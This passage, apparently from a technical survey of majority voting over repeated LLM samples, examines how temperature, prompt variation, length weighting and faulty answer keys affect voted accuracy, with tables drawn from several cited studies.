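| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.0 |

To explain the first row, Peng and colleagues divided the items by how often GPT-OSS-120B judged them correctly. It was right more than half the time on 80.2% of them, and on these, with seven votes, the majority was correct 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and zero with nine.

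The zero is partly an artefact of how Peng and colleagues sorted the items. They used the same nine verdicts that they then counted, so every item in the weaker group had at most four correct verdicts and was bound to lose a vote of nine. With fresh verdicts, some of those items would have won. The weaker group also can't explain the whole drop of 3.6 points. In plain accuracy, a fall from 10.5% to zero on 19.8% of the items would lower the score by 2.1 points, and gains on the other items would offset some or all of that. But the reported score is a balanced accuracy, which gives satisfied and unsatisfied requirements equal weight within each category. The full coding part has 698 satisfied requirements and only 145 unsatisfied ones, so losing a few votes on unsatisfied requirements can lower the score substantially.

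### Help and harm in two small models

Yang and colleagues counted how often a majority vote over five samples corrects a wrong answer and how often it replaces a correct one. They tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, each at 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits, on the first 200 problems of GSM8K and of MATH-500. Their baseline was one greedy answer rather than one sampled answer, so their results compare two methods and don't measure the gain from maj@1 to maj@5.

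| Model | Benchmark | Greedy | Vote of five | Vote helped | Vote harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16-bit | GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | GSM8K | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, 16-bit | GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | GSM8K | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
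| Gemma, 16-bit | MATH-500 | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | MATH-500 | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Voting changed many more answers than the modest net gains suggest. The 16-bit Qwen model gained 1.5 points on GSM8K because voting fixed 24 answers and broke 21. In the one case where voting lowered the score, it fixed eight answers and broke 14. This is weak evidence of a real loss, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time if both kinds of change were equally likely, and Yang and colleagues ran each combination only once.

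Most of the harm came from votes with no clear winner. Five samples from the 16-bit Qwen model contained 3.8 different answers on average. Across the models, the winning answer had at most two votes in 80–90% of the harmful cases, and in 42–67% of the harmful cases the correct answer was among the five samples but lost. More samples might have changed the outcome of some of these close votes. The slow decline in Liu's example is different, because there adding samples makes a wrong answer more likely to win.

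The oracle in this study is an ideal switch between the greedy answer and the vote. Its accuracy is the greedy score plus the share of questions that voting helped. Always voting also loses the share that voting harmed, so the oracle is ahead by exactly the harm rate. For the 4-bit Qwen model on MATH-500, the oracle reaches 16.5%, compared with 9.5% for always voting. It also uses only 23–30% of the compute, because it votes only where voting helps.

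Such a switch needs the answer key, so its score is an upper bound on what selective voting could achieve. The bound is generous because, with the key, a switch between any two imperfect attempts would beat both whenever each was sometimes right where the other was wrong, even if neither method was better. Yang and colleagues also built a switch that works without the key, using signals such as the model's confidence in its greedy answer. It used 36–79% less compute than always voting and kept about 98% of its accuracy, though with wide error margins, so it saved compute but did not recover the correct answers that voting had lost.

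### Predicting the curve from a few calls

An evaluator may want to know whether voting is worthwhile before paying for many samples. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) examines how much an evaluator can learn from two calls per question when the correct answers are known.

Calling the model twice on each question gives a, the share of all calls that are correct, and b, the share of questions on which both calls are correct. These are the benchmark averages of p and p², where p is the probability that a call answers a given question correctly. The accuracy of a three-vote majority is the average of 3p² − 2p³, so the only unknown is the average of p³. Liu proves that this average lies between b²/a and b − (a − b)²/(1 − a), and that no narrower range is possible without further information.

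In the example with success rates of 0.8 and 0.3, a is 0.60 and b is 0.42. The average of p³ must then lie between 0.294 and 0.339, which puts three-vote accuracy between 58.2% and 67.2%. The true figure is 62.4%, but two calls per question aren't enough to tell whether three votes beat one. For a model that is right more than half of the time, a gain is certain only if the two calls disagree more than twice as often as they are both wrong. Here they are both wrong on 22% of the questions and disagree on 36%, which is below the 44% threshold.

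With an unlimited vote, the same two numbers are consistent with any accuracy from 24% to 96%. Both extremes come from benchmarks on which the model is always right on 24% of the questions, always wrong on 4%, and has a success rate very close to one half on each of the remaining 72%. Voting brings accuracy near 96% if those rates are just above one half and near 24% if they are just below, and two calls per question cannot distinguish these cases.

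The bounds can still support a decision. Liu tested them with three small models on two yes-or-no tasks: whether two questions are duplicates, and whether a sentence answers a question. In two settings chosen in advance, the bounds showed, with 95% confidence, that three votes would gain at least 0.70 and 0.72 points. When Liu made a third call on 1,024 of the examples, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. In another setting, two calls to Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on only about 0.6% of the examples. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, so Liu could rule out a gain above 0.46 points, even after allowing for sampling error.

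Voting can also change which of two models scores higher. On the second task, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 scored 0.86 points below Llama 3.1-8B at temperature 0.2 with one call, but 1.04 points above it with five votes.

With J labelled calls per question, we can estimate a benchmark's accuracy for every majority vote up to size J, but in general we cannot determine it exactly for larger votes. The accuracy of a k-vote majority on one question is a polynomial of degree k in p, so its benchmark average depends on the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. J calls per question are enough to estimate only the first J of these averages. Liu proves that, for every J, two benchmarks can produce the same distribution of correct counts over J calls and still differ in a later step of the accuracy curve. Adding questions makes the estimates up to size J more precise but does not extend them to larger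 votes.

Any forecast beyond J votes therefore requires assuming how the success rates are distributed. A reasonable assumption can work well for forecasts a few votes ahead. Liu fitted a standard bell-curve model of question difficulty to two calls per example and predicted accuracy at three and five votes with an average error of about 0.2 points, over 18 combinations of task, model and temperature. The limit is much more sensitive to the assumption, because it depends on whether the success rates of close questions are above or below one half. If no question has a success rate within 0.1 of one half, about 150 votes are enough to guarantee a score within five points of the limit, but a fixed number of calls per question isn't generally enough to confirm that condition.

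These exact results apply to right-or-wrong votes under strict majority. If a question has one correct answer and several wrong ones, a strict majority for the correct answer also wins a plurality vote, so Liu's lower bounds on accuracy still hold. The upper bounds do not, because a correct answer can win a plurality with far less than half of the votes. To predict a plurality curve, an evaluator has to record how often the model gives each wrong answer, not just how many samples are correct.

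## Temperature and other sources of variety among samples

A majority vote over many samples returns the model's most probable answer. The probability of each answer depends on the temperature and the prompt as well as the model, so changing either may change how many samples the vote needs and which answer wins.

### From token scores to final answers

At each step, a model gives every token i a score z_i. With temperature T, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

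P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j.

A temperature below 1 widens the differences between the scores, and one above 1 narrows them. In a simplified version of the cyclist question, whose correct answer is 25, only three tokens can begin the solution, and the first token determines everything after it. Token A has a score of 0.59 and leads to the wrong answer, 40. Tokens B and C have scores of 0.18 and 0 and begin different solutions that both end in 25.

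At T = 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 1.18, 0.36 and 0. Their exponentials are 3.25, 1.43 and 1, which add up to 5.69, so token A has a probability of 3.25/5.69, or 57%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Answer 40 | Answer 25 | Limit of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 25% | 18% | 57% | 43% | Wrong |
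| 1 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 45% | 55% | Correct |
| 1.5 | 41% | 31% | 28% | 41% | 59% | Correct |

Token A is the most probable token at every temperature, because dividing all scores by the same positive number can't change their order. But the most probable answer changes as the temperature rises, because B and C both gain probability and lead to the same answer, so their combined probability eventually exceeds A's.

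Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. The probability of a text at temperature T is the product of its token probabilities at that temperature, and an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the texts that give that answer. Because temperature acts on the token probabilities, it can change which answer has the largest sum and is therefore favored by the vote. It could not do so if it rescaled the answer probabilities directly, since that would preserve the mode.

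### Too little randomness and too much

When sampling is nearly deterministic, all k samples give the same answer, so voting uses k times the compute of a single sample without improving accuracy.

A little randomness can be enough to move a model off a wrong greedy answer. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the success rate on individual questions depends on temperature. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. If the greedy answer was correct, the success rate started at 100% and fell as the temperature rose. If the greedy answer was wrong, the success rate started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. For many easy questions, that peak was very close to zero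 temperature.

At high temperatures, a model with a large vocabulary can become likely to sample an unsuitable token, because there are so many of them, even though each one is very improbable. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, illustrate this with a simulated model that has ten suitable next tokens with scores around 0 and 30,000 unsuitable ones with a score of −10. If all ten suitable tokens score exactly 0, the softmax probability of drawing an unsuitable token is 0.2% at T = 0.7, 12% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 1.5.

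The errors then compound. In the simulation, an unsuitable token raises the error rate for the next step from p to 1 − (1 − p)², which turns 12% into about 23%. A suitable token lowers the error rate again, though never below its starting value. Du and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in real models, where uncertainty about the next token grew slowly as the temperature rose and then jumped. The jump did not appear when they made the model follow its greedy text and used the higher temperature only to compute the probabilities. The flatter softmax alone therefore doesn't explain the jump, which they attribute to the model continuing from its own bad tokens.

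If broken chains of reasoning end in many different wrong answers, the correct answer can remain the most common one and win the vote even as single-sample accuracy falls. The vote then needs more samples to reach the same result.

### Faster convergence and a higher limit

Variety can help voting by reducing the number of samples the vote needs to settle, or by making it settle on the correct answer for more questions. In the table, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduces the number of samples needed. The correct answer's lead grows from 10 to 18 percentage points, so the number of samples needed for the vote to pick it 95% of the time falls from about 270 to about 80. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 changes the answer the vote settles on from wrong to correct.

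If a vote of ten samples scores higher at one temperature than at another, its limit (the modal-hit rate) may be higher, or the vote may just be closer to its limit. Comparing scores at a single sample count can't distinguish these explanations. To show that the limit has risen, an experiment needs enough samples for the vote to level off at both temperatures.

### Experiments with temperature and sample size

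In 2022, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature and other sampling settings for PaLM and reported that self-consistency was robust to these changes. Later experiments with more models and a wider range of temperatures showed larger effects.

Du and colleagues tested 13 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 200 problems from MATH, drawing 256 samples per problem at each temperature. For a fixed number of samples, voted accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then declined. With few samples the peak was at a lower temperature, and beyond about 32 samples it moved little. The following table shows how much accuracy a vote of 128 lost on average, compared with each model's own best temperature:

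| Temperature for all models | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in points | 8.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 7.2 |

The best temperature depended on how the model was trained. The original Mistral-7B scored within two points of its best at temperatures from 0.3 to 0.7, while for a version fine-tuned on mathematics the range was 0.5 to 1.5. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. They also built a method that needs no answer key and picks the temperature at which the model's uncertainty starts to rise sharply. On average, it scored 0.3 points below the best temperature, only half a point closer than using 0.7 for every model.

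These runs sampled from only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which excludes most unsuitable tokens. Without that limit, high temperatures could lower accuracy more. With 200 problems, a difference of two percentage points is only four problems, so the exact edges of each range are uncertain.

*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly examined how the vote's accuracy converges on GSM8K and MATH as samples are added. As the temperature rose, single-sample accuracy fell and the vote needed more samples to converge, but its final accuracy increased, often peaking near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, as Du and colleagues also found.

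This is evidence that variety can raise the limit, but it depends on a lenient test of convergence. Li and colleagues counted a vote as settled once five more samples changed accuracy by less than one question, and a curve that is still rising slowly can pass that test. Their results peaked at a temperature near 1, above the 0.3 to 0.7 that suited most general models in the other study. The two studies used mostly different models, and 128 samples may have been too few for some votes to settle at high temperatures.

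They then let the temperature adapt to each question. Their method draws five answers and compares the shares of the two most common ones. If the gap is small, it lowers the temperature by 0.1 so that the vote settles sooner, and if the gap is large, it raises the temperature by 0.1 to explore. It makes one more such adjustment halfway through and finally counts all the answers together. For 40 samples, the results over ten starting temperatures from 0.1 to 1 include:

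| Model and benchmark | Fixed, average | Adaptive, average | Fixed, best | Adaptive, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 36.5% | 38.7% | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 51.8% | 53.2% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 91.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The adaptive method mostly makes up for a badly chosen starting temperature. In these cases, it improves on the best fixed temperature by at most 0.2 points. The choice of temperature matters much less where accuracy is already high. The best temperature beats the average by one point on GSM8K, but by more than four points for the smallest model on MATH.

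Dufour and colleagues saw a similar dependence on model strength. They used a temperature of 0.7 for every model and task. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, voting over 50 samples raised accuracy over greedy decoding from 63.3% to 77.7% on MATH-500 and from 66.6% to 92.1% on Countdown, a number puzzle. Picking the best temperature on the test questions would have added at most four points for this model on any of the seven tasks, but up to 16.9 points for weaker models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's voting accuracy on Countdown peaked at a temperature of 0.12, which is close to greedy decoding.

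### When temperature makes little difference

Temperature had no reliable effect in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), which tested a stronger model on harder problems. GPT-OSS-120B attempted each of 50 olympiad-level problems from AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems, up to eight times. It could run Python code, confident attempts counted for more in the vote, and sampling stopped once four attempts agreed. At a temperature of 1, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Single runs scored 38 at a temperature of 0.5, 40 at 0.8, and 37 at 1.2 with an added filter on unlikely tokens. These differences are within ordinary variation between runs, although Nitarach calls 1 the optimum.

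More variety doesn't help if all samples share the same mistake. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) used voting to find errors in 100 data tables. The score was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged cells that are errors. Five samples at a temperature of 0.7 often flagged different cells, yet the vote scored below the average single sample on 62 tables. Tables with more varied samples gained no more from voting than tables with similar ones. At 0.7, the model still missed the cells it had missed at a temperature of zero.

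*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports a similar result for agents. The number of different action sequences rose with temperature for all four models, but voting still gained little.

### Samples from several temperatures

If different questions have different best temperatures, spreading the samples over several temperatures may work better than using one. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), using four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. On average, the share of questions with at least one correct sample was 7.3 percentage points higher for the combined samples than for those drawn at a temperature of 0.6 alone.

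The combined set was 12 times as large, which alone would raise coverage. A fairer comparison on AIME 2025 used 13,312 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature. After a check of the reasoning removed lucky guesses, the model solved no more problems than with 1,024 samples. Spreading the samples over several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. On one AIME problem, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 samples would contain no successes about 13.5% of the time.

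Orly and colleagues explain why a single temperature is often good enough for coverage. Suppose two hard questions have different best temperatures. Splitting the samples between those temperatures gives each question half as many attempts at its best temperature. If attempts at the other temperature rarely succeed, splitting beats a single compromise temperature only when each question succeeds more than twice as often at its best temperature as at the compromise. This is uncommon, because questions of similar difficulty tend to have overlapping ranges of good temperatures. In their experiments, the ideal mixture was about 10% better than any one fixed temperature for at least some numbers of samples. Most of that advantage disappeared once they chose the single temperature to suit the number of samples.

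Both studies measured coverage, which gains much more from rare successes than a vote does. Pooling equal numbers of samples from several temperatures amounts to voting over the average of their answer distributions. Wu and colleagues found that average accuracy was almost the same at every temperature. They used votes only to recognise easy questions and stop sampling them early, not to choose the final answer.

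### Varying the prompt

Some commercial reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the prompt is the main source of variety an evaluator can control. Early evidence for varying the prompt was weak, since Wang and colleagues gained little from reordering the worked examples.

Nitarach replaced some or all of the eight identical prompts with instructions to try small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. When all eight attempts used the same strategy, trying small cases scored 37, working backwards 39 and classifying first 36, compared with the baseline average of 39.3. Mixtures with three, five and six alternative prompts scored 40, 40 and 38. These results give no sign of a large benefit from varying the prompts, but single runs this close to the baseline can't establish Nitarach's conclusion that more diverse prompts perform worse.

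Nitarach also argues that no correlation between attempts remained to be removed, because all 19 estimates of it were negative. But the formula always gives a negative result, because it compares a problem's votes with the success rate calculated from those same votes. For N votes the result is −1/(N − 1), or −0.143 for eight, however the model behaves. The case against varied prompts therefore depends on the scores alone.

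In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared repeating the same request with varying it, using the same number of calls for each. The task was to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. They varied the layout of the request, not its wording. A request could show the target statement alone or with 16 others. When it included the others, the target could come first or last, and the request could ask for a label for the target only or for all 17 statements.

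On 30 targets, each with its own contract, four models gave 12 answers to one fixed layout and three answers to each of four layouts. Zhang and colleagues then calculated the expected accuracy of a vote over three calls, either identical or with three different layouts. An answer needed two votes, and a three-way split counted as wrong. For another 93 targets, they had only the varied requests. The table gives the accuracy of one call in per cent and the change from a vote of three in points:

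| Model | Identical, one call | Change from voting | Varied, one call | Change from voting | 93 others, one call | Change from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | 80.56 | −0.40 | 79.17 | +0.83 | 75.27 | −1.02 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 83.33 | 0 | 83.33 | +1.11 | 80.65 | +0.36 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 81.67 | +0.09 | 77.78 | +0.19 | 80.02 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.50 | +0.41 | 85.28 | +0.59 | 84.68 | −0.63 |

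On the 30 targets, voting over identical calls changed the four models' accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 points, and voting over varied calls changed it by +0.19 to +1.11. All eight confidence intervals include zero. On the other 93 targets, voting over varied calls lowered accuracy for three of the four models, again with intervals that include zero, so the apparent advantage of varied calls did not replicate.

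The gain from voting across varied layouts also depends on single-call accuracy. For GPT-5.6-Terra, varying the layouts lowered single-call accuracy by almost four points, and voting recovered only 0.19 of those points. Voting across varied layouts also cost more than twice as much as voting with identical ones, because some layouts required all 17 labels.

Voting could not correct many of the errors because the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the same answer in all 12 identical calls on each of the 30 targets. On the other 93 targets, 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors and 74% of Jev's were on targets where the model gave the same wrong answer 12 times, even though the layout varied.

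Shuffling the answer options and mixing different models also create variety, though each raises problems of its own.

### Randomness that lasts through a whole answer

Temperature sampling makes a fresh random draw at every token. Dufour and colleagues tested a different kind of randomness, in which each voter has a random bias toward some tokens and otherwise decodes greedily. The bias stays the same throughout an answer and across questions.

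They show with a small example that this can change the mode. A model has to choose A and then B, and has a 60% chance of choosing correctly at each step. If the randomness is fresh at each step, the sequences AB, AA, BB and BA have probabilities of about 36%, 24%, 24% and 16%, so a vote over many samples picks the correct sequence. With a fixed preference, a voter that strongly favours A picks A both times, and one that strongly favours B picks B both times. The chance of a correct choice at each step is still 60%, but AA and BB now have a probability of 40% each and AB only 20%, so the vote picks a wrong sequence. If the correct sequence had been AA, with A favoured at both steps, the fixed preference would have raised its probability from 36% to 60%.

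Fixed preferences let an evaluator test each voter on labelled examples and keep the best. From 1,000 voters, Dufour and colleagues kept the 50 that did best on 200 examples. With OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, these voters reached 81.3% on MATH-500, against 77.7% for 50 ordinary samples. Ordinary voting made no use of the labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show that this kind of randomness is better in itself.

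### Using differences in length

Samples also vary in length, and longer chains of reasoning tend to be wrong more often. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible reasons. A model may get stuck and repeat itself, longer chains have more room for errors, and some forms of reinforcement learning penalise long wrong answers less than short ones.

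Their method gives shorter chains more weight. It measures a chain's length, l, in standard deviations from the average and initially weights its vote by 1/(1 + e^l). A chain one standard deviation shorter than average gets a weight of 0.73, and a chain one standard deviation longer gets 0.27. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and always comes from the longer chains, while the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and always comes from the shorter ones. The wrong answer wins an ordinary vote, but after weighting it scores 0.13 and the correct answer scores 0.29. Weighting by length can therefore raise the limit without changing how the model samples.

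The method then adjusts the weights to the model and benchmark without an answer key. For each question, it treats the majority answer as correct and uses it to update its estimate of how length relates to correctness. Parascandolo and colleagues report consistent gains over plain voting across 11 models and eight datasets. When the majority is wrong, however, the method learns from a wrong label. If the common mistakes come from short chains, it gives those mistakes even more weight.

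Parascandolo and colleagues describe an alternative by Wu and others (2026), which sorts the chains into groups of similar length and keeps the three groups with the lowest entropy, a measure of disorder. This method discards all other chains, including any that are correct.

### A test of whether variety raises the plateau

Bay and Yearick pre-registered a direct test of whether more varied sampling raises the limit of majority voting, but left running it to later work. The test requires one model, at least 200 problems and several sampling configurations that differ in temperature, in how many unlikely tokens they exclude, or in the variety of prompts. Each configuration needs at least 256 attempts per problem, or at least 51,200 answers in total.

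For each configuration, the test measures the plateau (the level at which voting stops improving), the effective number of answers, and how strongly the answers correlate. Bay and Yearick predict that the plateau will be higher when answers are less correlated and will rise steadily with the effective number of answers. A plateau that stays the same across configurations would be evidence against these predictions.

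The results of Li and colleagues support the prediction at moderate temperatures. It can't hold at every temperature, because the effective number of answers keeps growing as the output turns into noise. The single peak that Du and colleagues observed is more plausible over a wide range, but the fall they saw at high temperatures could reflect slow convergence as well as a lower limiting accuracy. The proposed test would reduce this ambiguity but not remove it. By the two-standard-deviation rule, 256 attempts can separate two close answers only if their probabilities differ by at least about 0.125, and high temperatures tend to shrink such gaps.

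## Why voting adds little on a saturated benchmark

On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already scored above 90%, the best temperature scored only about a point higher than the average across temperatures. Voting also has little room to raise a score that is already high. How much it can add depends on why the model gets the remaining questions wrong.

### The gain from an unlimited vote

If a model answers each question correctly with some probability p, its single-sample accuracy is the average of p over all questions. The accuracy of an unlimited vote is the modal-hit rate, the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. Therefore

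gain from an unlimited vote = modal-hit rate − single-sample accuracy.

Adding up this difference question by question shows where the gain comes from. If the mode is correct, accuracy on the question rises from p to 1, a gain of 1 − p. If the mode is wrong, accuracy falls from p to 0, a loss of p. For N questions,

gain = (1/N) · [Σ (1 − p) over questions with a correct mode − Σ p over questions with a wrong mode].

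The first sum counts the wrong answers voting corrects, and the second counts the correct answers it discards. A model with 95% single-sample accuracy can gain at most five points, and it gains all five only if the correct answer is its most probable one on every question.

A vote over a few samples can score higher than a vote over unlimited samples, as in Liu's example, where the score rises and then falls as samples are added. But no vote can improve on single-sample accuracy by more than the single-sample error rate.

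### Slips, stable mistakes and faulty keys

A slip is an occasional wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right, such as an arithmetic error in one chain of reasoning. Voting removes slips with few samples. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, a majority vote over three samples is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time.

A stable mistake is a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the correct one. Voting makes the mistake more consistent, because the occasional correct sample is outvoted.

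Errors can also come from the benchmark. The answer key may be wrong on some questions, or it may accept only one of several defensible answers. A model that understands such a question will usually give an answer the key marks wrong, and voting makes it do so more consistently.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. On each of 950 questions, the model is right 99% of the time. Another 30 have an incorrect answer key, which the model's answer matches 5% of the time. On each of the last 20, the model is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer more often.

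| Questions | Number | Expected matches with the key, one sample | Matches, unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 950 | 940.5 | 950 |
| Wrong key | 30 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stable mistake | 20 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Whole benchmark | 1,000 | 948.0 (94.8%) | 950 (95.0%) |

Voting corrects 9.5 occasional errors but loses 7.5 matches with the answer key, so the score rises by only 0.2 points. Some of those lost matches don't reflect lost ability, because on questions where the key is wrong, the model scored only when it gave the key's wrong answer.

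If all wrong samples on a question give the same answer, a vote of three scores 95.4%, a vote of five 95.3% and a vote of 25 about 95.0%. The vote of three gains the most, at just 0.6 points.

The 0.2-point gain would be hard to measure. A score near 95% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it would typically vary by about that much on a different draw of similar questions. Comparing the vote with single-sample accuracy on the same questions removes most of this variation. If the single-sample baseline is averaged over many samples per question, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 points, and the gain is still only 1.4 standard errors. With one baseline sample per question, the standard error rises to 0.41 points.

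### Small gains in points, large cuts in errors

When a model's remaining errors are mostly slips, voting can add few points and still remove a large share of those errors. Llama-3-70B-Instruct is an example on GSM8K. Using logs that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, Bay and Yearick calculated that voting raised its accuracy from 93% to 97%, and that of the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 77% to 87%. The larger model gained fewer than half as many points, but its error rate fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. The smaller model's error rate fell from 23% to 13%.

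These models are long outdated, but a comparison of errors is just as useful for newer ones. The following table adds the limits that Komiyama and colleagues estimated for GPT-OSS-20B and Loo's result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which a second model picked the consensus answer:

| Model and benchmark | One sample | Voted | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 10 | 43% |
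| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 4 | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 12.0 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 90.0% | 15.6 | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 72.2% | 8.0 | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 92.8% | 96.0% | 3.2 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 1.6 | 80% |

Voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by more than twice as many points on GPQA Diamond as on MATH-500, but it removed only half as large a share of the model's errors on GPQA Diamond. Voting can correct occasional slips, which made up a large part of the errors on MATH-500. Most of the wrong answers on GPQA Diamond were the ones the model gave most often, so voting kept them.

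With unlimited samples per vote, the last column is a lower bound on the share of errors that were slips, meaning wrong answers to questions where the model's most common answer is correct. The net gain already subtracts the correct answers that voting lost, so voting must have repaired at least that many errors. By this reasoning, slips made up more than half of the larger Llama model's errors on GSM8K, although the published figures are rounded to whole points, so the bound could be anywhere from 46% to 67%.

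Error reductions of this size matter to someone who wants to use the answers, but near a benchmark's ceiling they come from very few questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's entire improvement on MATH-500 is a drop from 10 wrong answers to 2.

### How many keys are wrong

Voting can't repair a faulty question, so the number of faulty questions affects how much voting can still raise the score on a saturated benchmark. Vendrow et al. (2025) audited parts of 15 older benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed and corrected the answer key for one more. That is 9%, although their introduction gives 5% for GSM8K. One of the flawed questions begins with ten stalls of cows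 and later refers to "the twenty stalls". They found no flaws in two of the three logic benchmarks, but removed 86 of 250 questions (34%) from HotpotQA, a reading test, and 352 of 600 (59%) from VQA v2.0, which asks about images.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Of the virology questions its annotators checked, 57% had errors, mostly wrong answer keys.

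Models can still score points on faulty questions. Vendrow and colleagues found more flawed questions in GSM8K than the leading models had errors, so the models must have matched the answer key on many flawed questions. A model may read an ambiguous question the same way as the person who wrote the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* raises another possibility, that models saw the questions during training and memorised the wrong answers. If a memorised wrong answer is the model's most common answer, voting will raise the score on that question by making the model repeat the error more reliably.

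A grading program can reject correct answers even when the answer key is right, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) counts grading issues separately from ambiguous questions and wrong keys. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to pick 50 suspicious questions per benchmark for human review. On the benchmark where this worked best, reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of them. Grading problems can also distort the vote itself. If the program that counts the votes doesn't recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, it splits the votes for a correct answer between them.

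Bad grading can make a nearly saturated benchmark look hard. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined answers to three sets of physics questions drawn from public sources. They attributed 148 of 152 audited cases to the benchmark or its grader and four to the model. Removing flawed questions and correcting the grading raised average accuracy over four samples by a mean of 46 points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%, a gain that voting could not have produced.

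The same study re-graded the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and at least one of its four samples was correct on 91.4% of the remaining questions. A majority vote can't score higher than this coverage, so voting over four samples could add at most 12.7 points.

### Telling a faulty key from a stable mistake

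Repeated samples make slips easy to recognise, because the wrong answers are in the minority. Stable mistakes and errors in the answer key look alike, since in both cases the model consistently gives an answer that doesn't match the key.

Asking other models helps, but less than one might expect. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined medical questions that none of twelve models had answered correctly according to the answer key. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same alternative answer. An auditor, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, judged the keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, checked every objection. Both rejected the key on 59 of the 94 questions (63%). On the other 35, the key stood, which suggests that most of the models shared a mistake. The auditor may have shared some of those mistakes, since it is also a language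 model. The study has released the questions for clinicians to review.

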